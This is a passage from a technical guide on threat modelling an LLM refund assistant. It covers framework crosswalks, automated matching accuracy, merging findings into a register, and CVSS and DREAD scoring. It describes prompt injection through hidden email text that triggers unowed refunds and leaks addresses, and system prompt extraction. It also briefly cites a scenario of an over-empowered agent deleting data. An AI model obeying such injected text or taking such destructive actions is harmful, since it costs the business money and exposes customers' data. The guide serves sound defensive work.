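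The link between meta prompt extraction and insecure output handling is the hardest to justify. Meta prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal what is in its system prompt, as when a customer gets the refund assistant to reveal that claims under £30 need no photograph. Insecure output handling is the 2023 name for improper output handling, as when a web page runs code the model has written.

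- The entries are not the same, and neither is broader, because one is an attack and the other is a flaw in the software that receives the output.
- Insecure output handling does not cause the extraction in this case. The reply is an ordinary sentence in an email, and no program acts on it.
- A filter that looked for pieces of the system prompt in outgoing replies might have stopped the email. In that loose sense, a missing check on the output contributed to the leak, so the entries are related.

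The link is therefore defensible only if it means that the two entries are related. A team that read it as a closer match might make its application's replies safe to display in a browser and believe it had dealt with extraction. Sensitive information disclosure would have been a better match in the 2023 list. System prompt leakage, in the 2025 list, is better still, and OWASP had published that list about five months before the ThreMoLIA paper appeared.

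Linking the discovery of hallucinations to insecure output handling has a similar problem, because the 2023 list also had an entry for over-reliance, which covers people believing false output.

Six of OWASP's ten entries don't appear in the crosswalk. One of them is training data poisoning, although ATLAS has techniques for it. The omission is understandable, since nearly all the techniques in the table are specific to LLMs, but a reader could conclude that ATLAS doesn't cover poisoning. A crosswalk should distinguish between entries that have no match and entries that nobody tried to match.

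These errors matter more in a tool than in a paper, because a reader may notice an odd pairing in the table, but a program that used the table would repeat the mistake in every threat model it wrote.

### The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's crosswalk is much larger. The 2025 edition of its LLM list had links to other frameworks under each entry. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces these links with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and cites the version of each. The frameworks record such different things that their entries can't all correspond to OWASP's risks in the same way.

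| Frameworks in the appendix | What an entry is | Relation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK | An attacker's technique | The technique exploits the risk or brings it about |
| CWE | A weakness in a product | The weakness causes the risk |
| NIST AI 600-1, OWASP's agentic Top 10, OWASP's data security list, OWASP's scoring system for agentic risks | A risk | Same, broader, narrower, cause or merely related |
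| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Something an organisation should do or achieve | The action reduces the risk |

The last row needs a sixth relation, because a control is not a kind of risk or a cause of one.

Neither Invicti nor SC Media mentions types of relation when describing the appendix, and OWASP describes the guide only as "mapping risks to leading industry frameworks". A reader can often infer the relation from the kind of entry, as in the table above. This is hardest in the third row, where both sides are risks and could be related in many ways. For example, OWASP's excessive agency is a fault in the design, while its agentic entry on tool misuse describes something the agent does, possibly because of that fault, but the two can look like the same problem.

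OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Few companies could examine all 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework themselves. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to see which controls address a given risk. The shop can learn from a match that a control is relevant to excessive agency, but not whether the control is enough to stop the refund tool from paying out on a stranger's order.

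### Why links don't chain

A crosswalk from OWASP's list to nine frameworks makes it tempting to use the list as a hub. If an ATLAS technique and a CWE weakness both correspond to the same OWASP entry, a program could join the two links and match them to each other. This can go badly wrong, as a short chain shows:

1. Jedrzejewski and colleagues link system prompt extraction to insecure output handling.
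2. OWASP's entry on output handling is linked to cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a company that sells tests for AI agents, gives this as one result of exploiting the flaw.
3. Joining the links matches system prompt extraction to cross-site scripting.

The customer who learned about the £30 limit ran no code in anyone's browser. Encoding the text, the standard defence against cross-site scripting, would not have stopped the customer from reading the rule. The second link is sound, and the first is defensible if it means only that the two entries are related, but together they are not evidence for the third. Extraction and cross-site scripting might still occur in the same attack, but that would need separate evidence.

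Crosswalks that state the type of relation are safer, because some types do chain.

| A to B | B to C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | Same as | Same as |
| Narrower than | Narrower than | Narrower than |
| Narrower than | Broader than | Nothing |
| Can cause | Can cause | Nothing certain |
| Related to | Related to | Nothing |

Direct and indirect prompt injection are both narrower than prompt injection, but that doesn't make them the same. A similar mistake is harder to spot with causes. An injection can cause a false reply, and a false reply can cause a customer to return a kettle late, but an injection that makes the assistant misstate the kettle's colour won't cause a late return. "Can cause" is true of some cases at each link, and those cases may differ between links.

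Matching through a hub also quickly creates many pairs that nobody has checked. If OWASP's prompt injection entry had links to five ATLAS techniques and four CWE weaknesses, joining them would create 20 such pairs. Even when links can in principle be chained, the resulting match gets less reliable with each step. If 80% of the "same as" links in each crosswalk are correct and the errors are independent, both links in a chain of two are correct 64% of the time, and all three links in a chain of three only 51%.

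### When the numbers change

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. Real Python notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them. The numbers in the ThreMoLIA crosswalk show this effect.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
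| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |

Someone who looked up the plugin technique's match, LLM07, in the 2026 list would conclude that compromising a plugin corresponds to misinformation, which is odd enough to make most readers check. The same mistake is harder to catch for system prompt extraction, which is matched to LLM02. In the 2025 and 2026 lists, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure, a more sensible match than the LLM02 entry in the correct edition. A reader who checked only whether the match was plausible would therefore miss the mistake.

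Recording the name along with the number prevents this, but not every problem, because OWASP also merges, splits and redefines its entries. Respan traces the entries through all three editions, and its table is itself a crosswalk with several different relations in it:

- **Merged.** OWASP made the 2023 entry on model theft part of unbounded consumption. The shop could relabel an old finding about theft automatically, but it couldn't turn every finding about consumption back into one about theft. Real Python describes model theft as dropped, which is true of the heading but could lead a team to think the risk no longer has a place.
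- **Split.** The concerns of insecure plugin design went partly to excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and partly to supply chain, which covers where it came from. A program can't relabel an old finding about the courier's tool, because someone has to read it to see which problem it describes.
- **Redefined.** Over-reliance became misinformation in 2025, which moved the emphasis from the user's behaviour to the model's output. The two share a row in the table, but they are merely related. A supervisor who approves refunds without reading the summaries is relying too much on the model even if every summary is correct.
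- **Widened.** Prompt injection kept its name and number, but the 2026 entry adds instructions hidden in images and sound. A test that met the old definition may not meet the new one.

Respan advises teams to record which edition their findings refer to. A crosswalk should likewise give the version of each framework and the date they were compared. OWASP sensibly cites versions in its appendix. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the appendix will soon omit techniques, but readers can at least see which release it covers.

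### Crosswalks that programs can read

A PDF table has little room to record each match's type of relation, both frameworks' versions, a date and a reason. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), which grew out of work on biomedical vocabularies, puts each match in its own row of a plain text file, with named columns for these details. A row for the two prompt injection entries might contain the following.

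| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | ATLAS, LLM prompt injection |
| Subject's version | 2026.05 |
| Predicate | Broad match |
| Object | OWASP, LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Object's version | 2026 |
| Justification | A person compared the definitions |
| Confidence | 0.8 |
| Comment | OWASP also includes input from honest users |

The predicate is the type of relation. SSSOM files usually take it from SKOS, a web standard for describing vocabularies, which has exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. The direction is easy to get wrong, because "A broad match B" means that B is the broader entry. SKOS lets a program chain exact matches but not close or related ones, and this restriction would have blocked the inference from prompt extraction to cross-site scripting. SKOS has no predicate for causes. A team can add one, because SSSOM accepts predicates from other vocabularies, but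 other people's software may not be able to interpret it.

SSSOM's justification column shows how someone arrived at a match. This would have suited the work linking ATT&CK to ATLAS for healthcare, where most matches had to be inferred. SSSOM can also record that two entries do not match, so the next person doesn't have to compare them again.

IBM's open-source tool AI Risk Atlas Nexus applies these ideas to AI risks. It brings several taxonomies into one data model, including IBM's own AI Risk Atlas, NIST AI 600-1, the MIT repository and OWASP's LLM list, and stores the mappings between them in SSSOM's format. A program can look up a risk in one taxonomy and retrieve its matches in the others, along with the type of each match. For a company that reports the same findings to several customers or regulators, this is more convenient than searching through appendices.

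But a good format does not make the matches correct. Someone could enter ThreMoLIA's link between extraction and output handling as an exact match, and the file would still be valid. The format's advantage is that it makes the claim precise enough for a reviewer to reject. A small team like the shop's can get most of this benefit without the software by adding columns for the relation, the versions and the reason to its own spreadsheet.

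### How well software finds the matches

Comparing the ten risks in OWASP's list with the 101 techniques in ATLAS by hand would mean considering 1,010 pairs, so it makes sense to have software propose the matches. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *THREATFOREST*. Their system reads an application's source code, uses LLMs to write threats and attack trees, and then looks for a catalogued technique that matches each step. The catalogues they name include ATT&CK and CAPEC, MITRE's list of attack patterns, but not ATLAS.

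The matching works by text similarity. A model called ATTACK-BERT, trained on descriptions of attacks, converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The system then calculates the cosine similarity of the vectors for the step (s) and the technique (t):

similarity = (s · t) / (|s| |t|)

The numerator multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Texts whose vectors point in the same direction score 1. The system keeps several of the highest-scoring techniques as candidates for a person or an LLM to choose from.

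Leo and colleagues tried the system on seven sample applications, one of which used generative AI. On average it produced 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each. A panel of LLMs rated the results, with some review by human experts. The panel scored the threats, attack trees and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but rated only 29% of the matches to techniques as defensible. When the researchers used the same LLM to do the whole analysis in a single call, 63% of its matches were rated defensible.

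Similar wording is a poor guide to how an attack works. For example, the step "the attacker changes the refund policy in the document store" should match ATT&CK's technique for manipulating stored data. But the technique for modifying domain policies, which are settings that control the computers on a company's network, might well score higher because it also involves changing a policy. Even with better training, the similarity formula gives the same result whichever text comes first, so a high score at best suggests that two entries are related, without showing which is broader or which is the cause of the other.

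The comparison with the single call is less clear than it looks from the scores. The full system produced much more material, so it may have had to match more obscure steps. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges tend to favour their own output, which could have helped the single call if the panel included the model that made it. They added a checker that could only lower scores, which guards against leniency but not necessarily against favouritism. They also report that the judges agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but similar models may make the same mistakes. Still, the gap is wide, and 29% is too low for anyone to use the matches unchecked, while more than a third of the LLM's own matches also failed.

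Sorting threats into STRIDE's six categories should be easier than choosing from hundreds of techniques. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five LLMs the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which categories applied. They compared the answers with classifications from their own earlier work and from published standards. They tried each model with and without examples in the prompt, and with and without internet search. Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither examples nor search to 71% with both.

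Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that never assigned any category would be right 61% of the time. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the answer is "no" for 22 of them in the reference classification. The researchers also report F1, which combines the share of assigned categories that are correct with the share of correct categories that the model found. That program would score 0 on F1, while the models averaged 52% with the plainest prompt and somewhat more with examples and search.

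For eavesdropping on a connection inside the network, nearly all the models' answers listed only "information disclosure". The reference also listed spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper may learn enough to impersonate someone or alter data later. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy conclude that LLMs may overlook these second-order threats. For a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly relays and alters messages, the models mostly omitted repudiation, so a team using their answers to choose controls might not think of keeping signed records.

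However, the disagreement is partly about whether a threat's categories should include what it can cause as well as what it is. Eavesdropping *is* information disclosure and *can cause* spoofing. The prompt asked which categories a threat "may belong to", so a model could reasonably leave out the consequences. The reference classification is also inconsistent. For an attacker who impersonates the part of the network that admits phones, it lists only information disclosure, which is the consequence, and omits spoofing, which is what the attacker does. All five models answered "spoofing" every time and lost marks for it. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy explain that they classified this threat from the phone user's point of view, and they acknowledge that other classifications may also be valid.

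The benefit of examples is uncertain too. With examples and no internet search, all five models classified one threat perfectly, but one of the examples was a very similar attack with the same answer. The study dates from May 2025, so newer models may do better, particularly if given a full description of the threat instead of just its name.

A team can avoid part of the problem by asking separately what the event is and what it could lead to. For the email about order 48213, the answers might be elevation of privilege for the refund and information disclosure for the stranger's address in the reply. The team would then have a cause and a consequence to record, and could more easily check an LLM's proposal by testing each answer against the diagram.

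## Merging the findings into one threat register

Whichever procedure the shop follows, its findings will use terms from several taxonomies. The shop needs to merge these findings into one threat register, a list in which each row describes a single threat with its cause, rating, control and owner. Suppose the shop's analysts have recorded 15 findings using STRIDE, OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and LINDDUN.

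| No. | Framework and entry | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE, elevation of privilege | A customer gets a refund that needed a supervisor's approval |
| 2 | STRIDE, information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | STRIDE, tampering | An employee changes the refund policy in the document store |
| 4 | STRIDE, denial of service | One unresolved case uses up the day's budget for model calls |
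| 5 | OWASP, prompt injection | Hidden text gets three orders refunded |
| 6 | OWASP, excessive agency | The refund tool pays for any order |
| 7 | OWASP, sensitive information disclosure | The refund tool's confirmation contains a name and address |
| 8 | OWASP, misinformation | The model takes the 30-day return limit for 60 days, so it misinforms customers and refunds late returns |
| 9 | OWASP, unbounded consumption | A confusing email keeps the code calling the model |
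| 10 | OWASP, hidden context exposure | A customer learns that claims under £30 need no photograph, then sends false claims for £29 |
| 11 | ATLAS, indirect prompt injection | Hidden text about order 48213 produces a refund and a stranger's address |
| 12 | ATLAS, system prompt extraction | The assistant recites its instructions |
| 13 | ATLAS, valid accounts | An intruder uses a stolen password to change the refund policy |
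| 14 | LINDDUN, data disclosure | The prompt contains the customer's whole record |
| 15 | LINDDUN, linking | The provider connects a customer's complaints and infers an illness |

Pasting these findings into a spreadsheet would not give the shop one row per problem. Findings 1, 5 and 6 concern the same payments, and finding 10 contains two separate problems. Some of the duplication comes from the frameworks. OWASP explains in its scoring system for agentic risks that some repetition across the ten entries is intentional because many real examples share the same causes. The repetition helps people who read only one entry, but a team that turns each entry into a row copies it into the register.

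### One sentence for each threat

Duplicates are easier to spot if the team rewrites every finding to the same pattern. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a free tool for this, Threat Composer. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* sets out a pattern in which each sentence names a threat source, its prerequisites, what it can do, the impact, and the affected assets.

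That pattern has no place for the part of the system involved, which the team needs to know because it has to build the control somewhere. Leo and colleagues record the affected components with each threat, and their program checks that its scan of the application also found them. AWS's *CreateThreat*, which documents the threat records in another AWS tool, includes an optional field that ties a threat to an element of the data-flow diagram. With the component added, the pattern becomes:

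A [source] with [precondition] can [action] through [component], which leads to [consequence] and harms [asset].

The wording can vary as long as all six parts are present. The pattern also separates the different kinds of items that frameworks list. Finding 6 is a design flaw, so it supplies a precondition, while finding 5 supplies an action and finding 1 a consequence. The pattern also covers accidents, because AWS defines the source as the "actor or origin" of the threat, which can be an honest customer.

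Writing a full sentence also reveals what an analyst left out. Finding 2 doesn't explain how another customer's address got into the reply. It may have come from a refund confirmation, or the code may have retrieved the wrong record because somebody forged the sender's address. The two causes would need different controls, so someone has to ask the analyst which one the finding describes.

Findings 8, 10 and 11 each need two sentences because they have two consequences. Splitting them gives 18 statements.

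| Statement | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | A customer whose claim needs a supervisor's approval can ask for the money anyway, and the refund tool pays without approval, at the shop's expense |
| 2 | A customer who asks about someone else's order can receive its refund confirmation through the reply channel, which reveals a stranger's address |
| 3 | An employee with editing rights can put a false rule in the document store, which leads to wrong decisions and costs the shop or its customers money |
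| 4 | A customer with a problem the model can't solve can keep the orchestrating code busy until the day's budget runs out, which leaves others without service |
| 5 | A customer whose parcels arrived can hide a false approval in an email, which leads the refund tool to pay three claims with the shop's money |
| 6 | A customer can name any order, because the refund tool doesn't check it, and the tool pays a refund at the shop's expense |
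| 7 | A customer who mistypes an order number can trigger a confirmation that the reply channel sends out, at the cost of a stranger's privacy |
| 8a | An honest customer who asks about returns can receive a false return period through the reply channel, which may cost the customer a refund or the shop a late return |
| 8b | An honest customer who is late returning a kettle can ask for a refund, and the refund tool pays because the model misread the limit, at the shop's expense |
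| 9 | A customer who writes a confusing email can keep the orchestrating code calling the model, which runs up the shop's bill |
| 10a | A customer who asks about the rules can learn through the reply channel that small claims need no photograph, so the shop's rules are no longer secret |
| 10b | A customer who knows the £30 limit can send false claims for £29, which the refund tool pays with the shop's money |
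| 11a | A customer who knows a stranger's order number can request a refund in hidden text, and the refund tool pays it with the shop's money |
| 11b | A customer who knows a stranger's order number can request the buyer's details in hidden text, and the reply channel sends them, at the cost of the stranger's privacy |
| 12 | A customer who asks for the system prompt can receive it through the reply channel, so the shop's instructions are no longer secret |
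| 13 | An intruder with a stolen password can put a false rule in the document store, which leads to wrong decisions and costs the shop or its customers money |
| 14 | The provider, which receives whole customer records from the orchestrating code, can keep data that no claim required, at the cost of customers' privacy |
| 15 | The provider, which receives an account number from the orchestrating code with every prompt, can connect a customer's complaints and infer an illness, at the cost of her privacy |

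### A rule for merging

The rule suggested here, which is not part of any published framework, is to merge statements that share a component, a path to that component, and a control that would stop them all. Statements that differ in any of these stay in separate rows, linked as cause and effect where one threat helps cause the other.

The path is the route through the data-flow diagram from the source to the component. It doesn't depend on the content of the text, so an email with hidden instructions takes the same path as an ordinary one. The control must be one the shop would really use, because otherwise switching off the assistant would count as a control for every threat.

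Applied to the 18 statements, the rule gives eight rows.

| Row | Statements | Component | Path | Control | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund the shop does not owe | 1, 5, 6, 8b, 11a | Refund tool | Email → code → model → code → refund tool | The tool checks the sender, the order and a protected copy of the policy | B |
| B. Stranger's address in a reply | 2, 7, 11b | Reply channel | As in A, then confirmation → code → model → code → reply channel | The same check, or confirmations without addresses | |
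| C. Exposed instructions | 10a, 12 | Reply channel | Email → code → model → code → reply channel | The refund tool applies the rules, and the prompt leaves them out | A, D |
| D. Repeated small claims | 10b | Refund tool | As in A | A limit on claims per customer | |
| E. False policy | 3, 13 | Document store | Staff login → document store | A second person approves every change | A, F |
| F. False return period | 8a | Reply channel | As in C | The code inserts the period from the policy | |
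| G. Case that never closes | 4, 9 | Orchestrating code | Email → code → model, repeatedly | A limit on steps per case | |
| H. Too much data sent to the provider | 14, 15 | Orchestrating code | Customer records → code → model | The code sends only the necessary fields and a random case number | |

Rows A and D have the same component and path but need different controls, because the £29 claims comply with the rules and would pass the policy check. Rows C and F also differ only in their control. In row H, the control is imperfect because customers sign their emails, so the shop should record that some risk remains.

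A single control has to stop every threat in a row, so comparing statements in pairs isn't enough. Statements 3 and 13 can share row E because a second person's approval would stop both the employee in statement 3 and the intruder in statement 13. A second login step, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, would stop the intruder but not the employee. Now suppose an intruder with the same password only reads the support notes. The login step would stop this too, but the approval wouldn't, because the intruder changes nothing. If the shop merged statements in pairs, all three threats would end up in one row because the other two each share a control with statement 13, yet neither control stops all three. Reading the notes therefore needs its own row.

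The framework entries then become labels on the rows. AWS reports that customers who tag their threats in Threat Composer most often use the STRIDE category and a priority. Moia and colleagues also list STRIDE categories and OWASP entries beside each risk. They give remote code execution four STRIDE categories and missing logs no OWASP entry. A row can have several labels from one framework or none, but a register with one row per framework entry would repeat remote code execution and could omit missing logs.

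### Testing the rule on three cases

The email about order 48213 has two consequences, a refund and the disclosure of a stranger's address. The rule puts them in separate rows because the refund tool makes the payment, while the address passes through the model to the reply channel. One check on the order would stop both, but separate rows are useful if the shop later adds a tool that looks up orders without refunding them. Row B, the disclosure, would then need attention again even though row A, the refund, was still under control.

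AWS makes a similar split in its example healthcare application. In one threat, injected prompts return other patients' data, and in another they delete it. The rule also separates them, because read-only database access would prevent the deletion but not the disclosure.

In the second case, a customer gets the assistant to reveal its instructions and uses them to write a better injection. The disclosure goes through the reply channel and the injection ends at the refund tool, so these are separate rows with a link from C to A. Because of this link, the shop should rate row A assuming that attackers know the instructions. It should rate row C only for harm that isn't already in another row, such as a competitor copying the prompt, so that it doesn't count the false refunds twice.

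In the third case, an honest customer returns a kettle late and the model wrongly requests a refund. The rule merges this accident with the malicious email, because both requests reach the refund tool the same way and the same check stops them. One OWASP scenario similarly combines accidents and attacks. In it, an agent with too much power destroys data after either an injection or a misinterpreted instruction. For example, it might misinterpret a request to clear a cache as an order to delete everything on the machine.

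The shop still needs separate estimates for the accident and the attack, but it can add them because they cover different payments. If it pays 500 refunds of £40 a month and 2% are mistakes, the accidents cost £400. If malicious emails cost another £40, the expected loss for the row is £440 a month. Statements 1, 5 and 6 describe the same malicious emails, so counting £40 for each would overstate the loss.

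A drawback of the rule is that the team has to think about controls while it is still organising its threats. It might then settle on the first control that comes to mind and merge too many findings. Keeping the original findings makes this easier to undo.

### Rating the threats

The simplest method is to multiply likelihood by impact, as in the risk assessment of the healthcare assistant. The result looks more exact than it is, because an impact of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2. OWASP warns about this kind of scale in its own scoring system. Estimating impact in money avoids this problem where the shop can do it, as with the refunds.

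DREAD, an older Microsoft method, rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and adds the scores. The total can hide large differences, as in these invented ratings.

| Row | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund the shop does not owe | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
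| E. False policy | 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 32 |

The first threat is easy to carry out but affects few people, while the second is difficult but could affect almost everyone. The ratings are useful for discussion, but the totals don't help the shop decide which threat to fix first. Rating discoverability also lowers the total for flaws that are merely hard to notice.

CVSS combines eight ratings in version 3.1. Four cover how hard the attack is, three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one covers whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Consider a flaw that anyone can reach over the network, with low attack complexity and no need for another user to do anything. It makes the service unavailable and does no other damage. If the damage stays within one component, the calculation is:

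exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × privileges × 0.85 (no user interaction)

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 (high loss of availability)

The weight for privileges is 0.27 if the attacker needs high privileges and 0.85 if they need none. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place.

| | High privileges | No privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 1.23 | 3.89 |
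| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Sum | 4.83 | 7.48 |
| Score | 4.9 | 7.5 |

The score for row G depends on whether only an administrator can start the loop or any customer can start it by email. The shop therefore can't copy a score from another application without checking who can carry out the attack.

CVSS also leaves out much of what matters to the shop. It has no rating for financial loss, so a £40 refund and an £8,000 refund could get the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent attacks that run up the cost of model calls or trap an agent in a loop. They had to approximate these with existing ratings, which made different attacks look similar.

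CVSS 4.0 may still underrate some threats to LLM applications. *SkillVetBench* (2026) used it to score flaws in agent skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Prompt injection averaged 3.57 out of 10 and data exposure 1.84, but an LLM judge classed the data exposure cases as suspicious. According to *SkillVetBench*, CVSS missed dangers in the skills' written instructions that could cause an agent to send data out. However, the judge may have been too cautious, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than a record of actual harm.

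OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS) is meant to close the gap for agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines the CVSS 4.0 score of a published flaw with a rating for agentic risk, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing mitigations. This could show that the same flaw is more serious in an agent that pays refunds than in one that only answers questions. But nobody publishes scores for flaws in the shop's own code, so the shop would have to work out the CVSS score itself first.

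*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) also starts with likelihood and impact, then adjusts for factors such as regulation and the system's operating environment, and finally simulates how the risk might vary. The scores are meant for uses such as AI risk registers. The paper's criticism of fixed scores is fair because models and data change, but running simulations on the shop's guesses wouldn't make them more accurate.

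Likelihood times impact is probably enough for a small register, with estimates in pounds where possible. CVSS is more useful for known flaws in the shop's software libraries, since those flaws often have a published score.

### How scores change with the scenario

Moia and colleagues rated 52 threats with CVSS 3.1 and then rated risks again for specific applications. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 in a cloud application but 5.0 when the model runs on the user's device, because the attacker then needs physical access to the device. They note that a different design sometimes removes a threat completely.

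However, they wrongly say that the score for wasting a victim's paid tokens rose on the device because the privileges required fell from high to none. In their own tables, the original attack already required no privileges, and the score fell from 6.9 to 4.8. The general point still holds, as the calculation for row G shows.

Moia and colleagues point out that CVSS gives insider threats the same severity whether a company runs its own servers or rents them, although renting may give more people access. That difference affects likelihood, which the shop would have to estimate separately.

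They also rated the 52 threats with OWASP's older Risk Rating method, which averages eight ratings for likelihood and four for technical impact. The two methods often disagree. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. Extracting a system prompt, row C in the shop's register, scored 3.1 (low) under CVSS but high under OWASP's method. Most of the OWASP impact score for that threat comes from the difficulty of tracing the attacker, which isn't a factor in CVSS. A shop that keeps good logs might reasonably rate the threat lower.

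Even within OWASP's method, a threat's label can conflict with its numerical score. Moia and colleagues multiplied likelihood by impact and got 33.1 for a threat labelled medium and 24.4 for one labelled high. This happens because the method sorts average likelihood and average impact into low, medium or high before combining them, and high starts at 6. The first threat averaged 5.8 on both, just short of high. The second averaged 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, so its likelihood counted as high. The shop should keep the ratings behind each label so it can see when a small change in them would change a threat's level.

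### The rated register and its duplicates

The shop rates each of its eight rows for likelihood and impact. A likelihood of 5 means "every month", and an impact of 5 means "could ruin the business or harm many customers". The ratings are invented. The last column shows the effect of making the refund tool check each order.

| Row | Labels | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
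| A. Refund the shop does not owe | STRIDE elevation of privilege; OWASP prompt injection, excessive agency, misinformation; ATLAS indirect prompt injection | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| B. Stranger's address in a reply | STRIDE information disclosure; OWASP sensitive information disclosure; ATLAS indirect prompt injection | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| C. Exposed instructions | OWASP hidden context exposure; ATLAS system prompt extraction | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
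| D. Repeated small claims | OWASP hidden context exposure (as a cause) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| E. False policy | STRIDE tampering; ATLAS valid accounts | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| F. False return period | OWASP misinformation | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| G. Case that never closes | STRIDE denial of service; OWASP unbounded consumption | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| H. Too much data sent to the provider | LINDDUN data disclosure, linking | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

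Each label should also include the edition of its framework. Someone should check any label that software proposed, because few of the matches made by Leo and colleagues' system were defensible.

If the shop had instead listed all 18 statements separately, with the same ratings, the five from row A would take the first five places and the three from row B the next three. If the shop had money to deal with the top five entries, it would spend all of it on one problem. In the merged register, the top five rows are A, B, E, H and G. A manager counting threats rated 12 or more would find eight in the unmerged list and two in the merged one.

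Moia and colleagues' ratings show the same effect. Nine ways of getting round a model's safety training have identical CVSS ratings and score 7.6. Only two of the 52 threats score higher, so these nine rank third to eleventh. Moia and colleagues listed them separately on purpose and acknowledge that researchers often give similar attacks different names. Separate entries are reasonable in a survey of attacks, but a company with one control for all nine would do better to combine them into one row and use the variants as tests.

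Merging too much also distorts priorities. If the shop put the false policy in row A, it might close the row once the refund tool had its own copy of the rules. Customers could still get wrong answers or refusals because the model would still read the false policy.

### One control for several rows

The check in the refund tool closes rows A and B, because it blocks the forbidden payments and the confirmations that would follow them. Row E stays open because a false policy can still cause wrong replies and refusals, but it can no longer cause wrong payments, so the shop lowers the row's impact from 5 to 3. Sending too much data to the provider then becomes the highest-rated threat.

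AWS notes that some organisations start with the control that helps against the most threats, and others with the threats that carry the highest risk. Either approach would lead the shop to start with this check. AWS adds that if one control appears in 90% of a team's mitigations, implementing it well will reduce risk across all the threats those mitigations address. But because rows A and B both depend on this check, one mistake in it could expose the shop to both threats.

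AWS therefore recommends that each threat have at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. For row A, the shop could add a daily report of refunds that break the policy. The report should not share code with the check, because a bug in that code might let bad refunds through and also hide them from the report.

### Owners, tests and changes that reopen a row

Each row needs an owner who can change its control. AWS recommends that the people closest to building and running an application own the whole threat model, with support from the security team. But AWS's record format has no field for an owner, although it has fields for who created a threat and who last updated it, either of which may be a software agent. The shop should add an owner column that gives one person's job title, as below.

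| Row | Owner | Test | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund tool developer | Send forbidden refund requests straight to the tool, which must reject all of them | The policy changes or the assistant gets another way to pay |
| B | Refund tool developer | Ask for a refund on another test customer's order, and check that the reply contains no address | Confirmations change or somebody adds a tool that looks up orders |
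| C | Orchestrating code developer | Ask for the instructions in 20 ways, and check that no answer reveals a rule an attacker could use | Somebody edits the system prompt or the model changes |
| D | Payments manager | Send four £29 claims from one test account, and check that the fourth goes to a person | The £30 limit or the claim limit changes |
| E | Support manager | Try to publish a policy change from one account | Anyone gains editing rights or the store accepts documents from a new source |
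| F | Support manager | Ask 50 questions about returns, and compare each answer with the policy | The policy, the model or the code that inserts the period changes |
| G | Orchestrating code developer | Send a problem with no solution, and check that the code stops at the limit | The assistant gets a new tool or the model or its price changes |
| H | Data protection lead | Compare the fields in a sample of prompts with the permitted list | The provider changes its terms or the code sends a new field |

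The test for row A bypasses the model, so a failure points directly to the check. The shop should also send some malicious emails through the whole system, in case the assistant can reach the payment service without going through the tool. AWS uses its threat models to decide what penetration testers should examine and to write automated tests that run whenever developers change the software.

AWS lists example reasons for a review, including new threat intelligence and features that significantly alter data flows, authentication, authorisation or logging. For an LLM application, a change of model is also a reason, even if the shop's own code stays the same. The shop would then repeat the tests for rows C, F and G, which depend partly on the model's behaviour. Row A can stay closed because the refund tool applies the same rules whichever model makes the request.

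A closed row should stay in the register with its original findings, because a new control can undo a merge. Suppose the shop finds its policy check too expensive to maintain and relies on a filter for hidden text instead. The filter might stop the malicious email, but it wouldn't stop the model from wrongly accepting an honest customer's late return. The owner would have to reopen Row A as at least two rows, and could use the original findings to sort the statements between them.

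## How much the frameworks cover, alone and together

The eight rows of the shop's register carry labels from the frameworks that helped the analysts find them. OWASP's LLM list supplies labels for six rows, STRIDE and ATLAS for four each, and LINDDUN for one. These counts are a small measurement of coverage, which is the share of a stated reference list of threats that a framework or method addresses:

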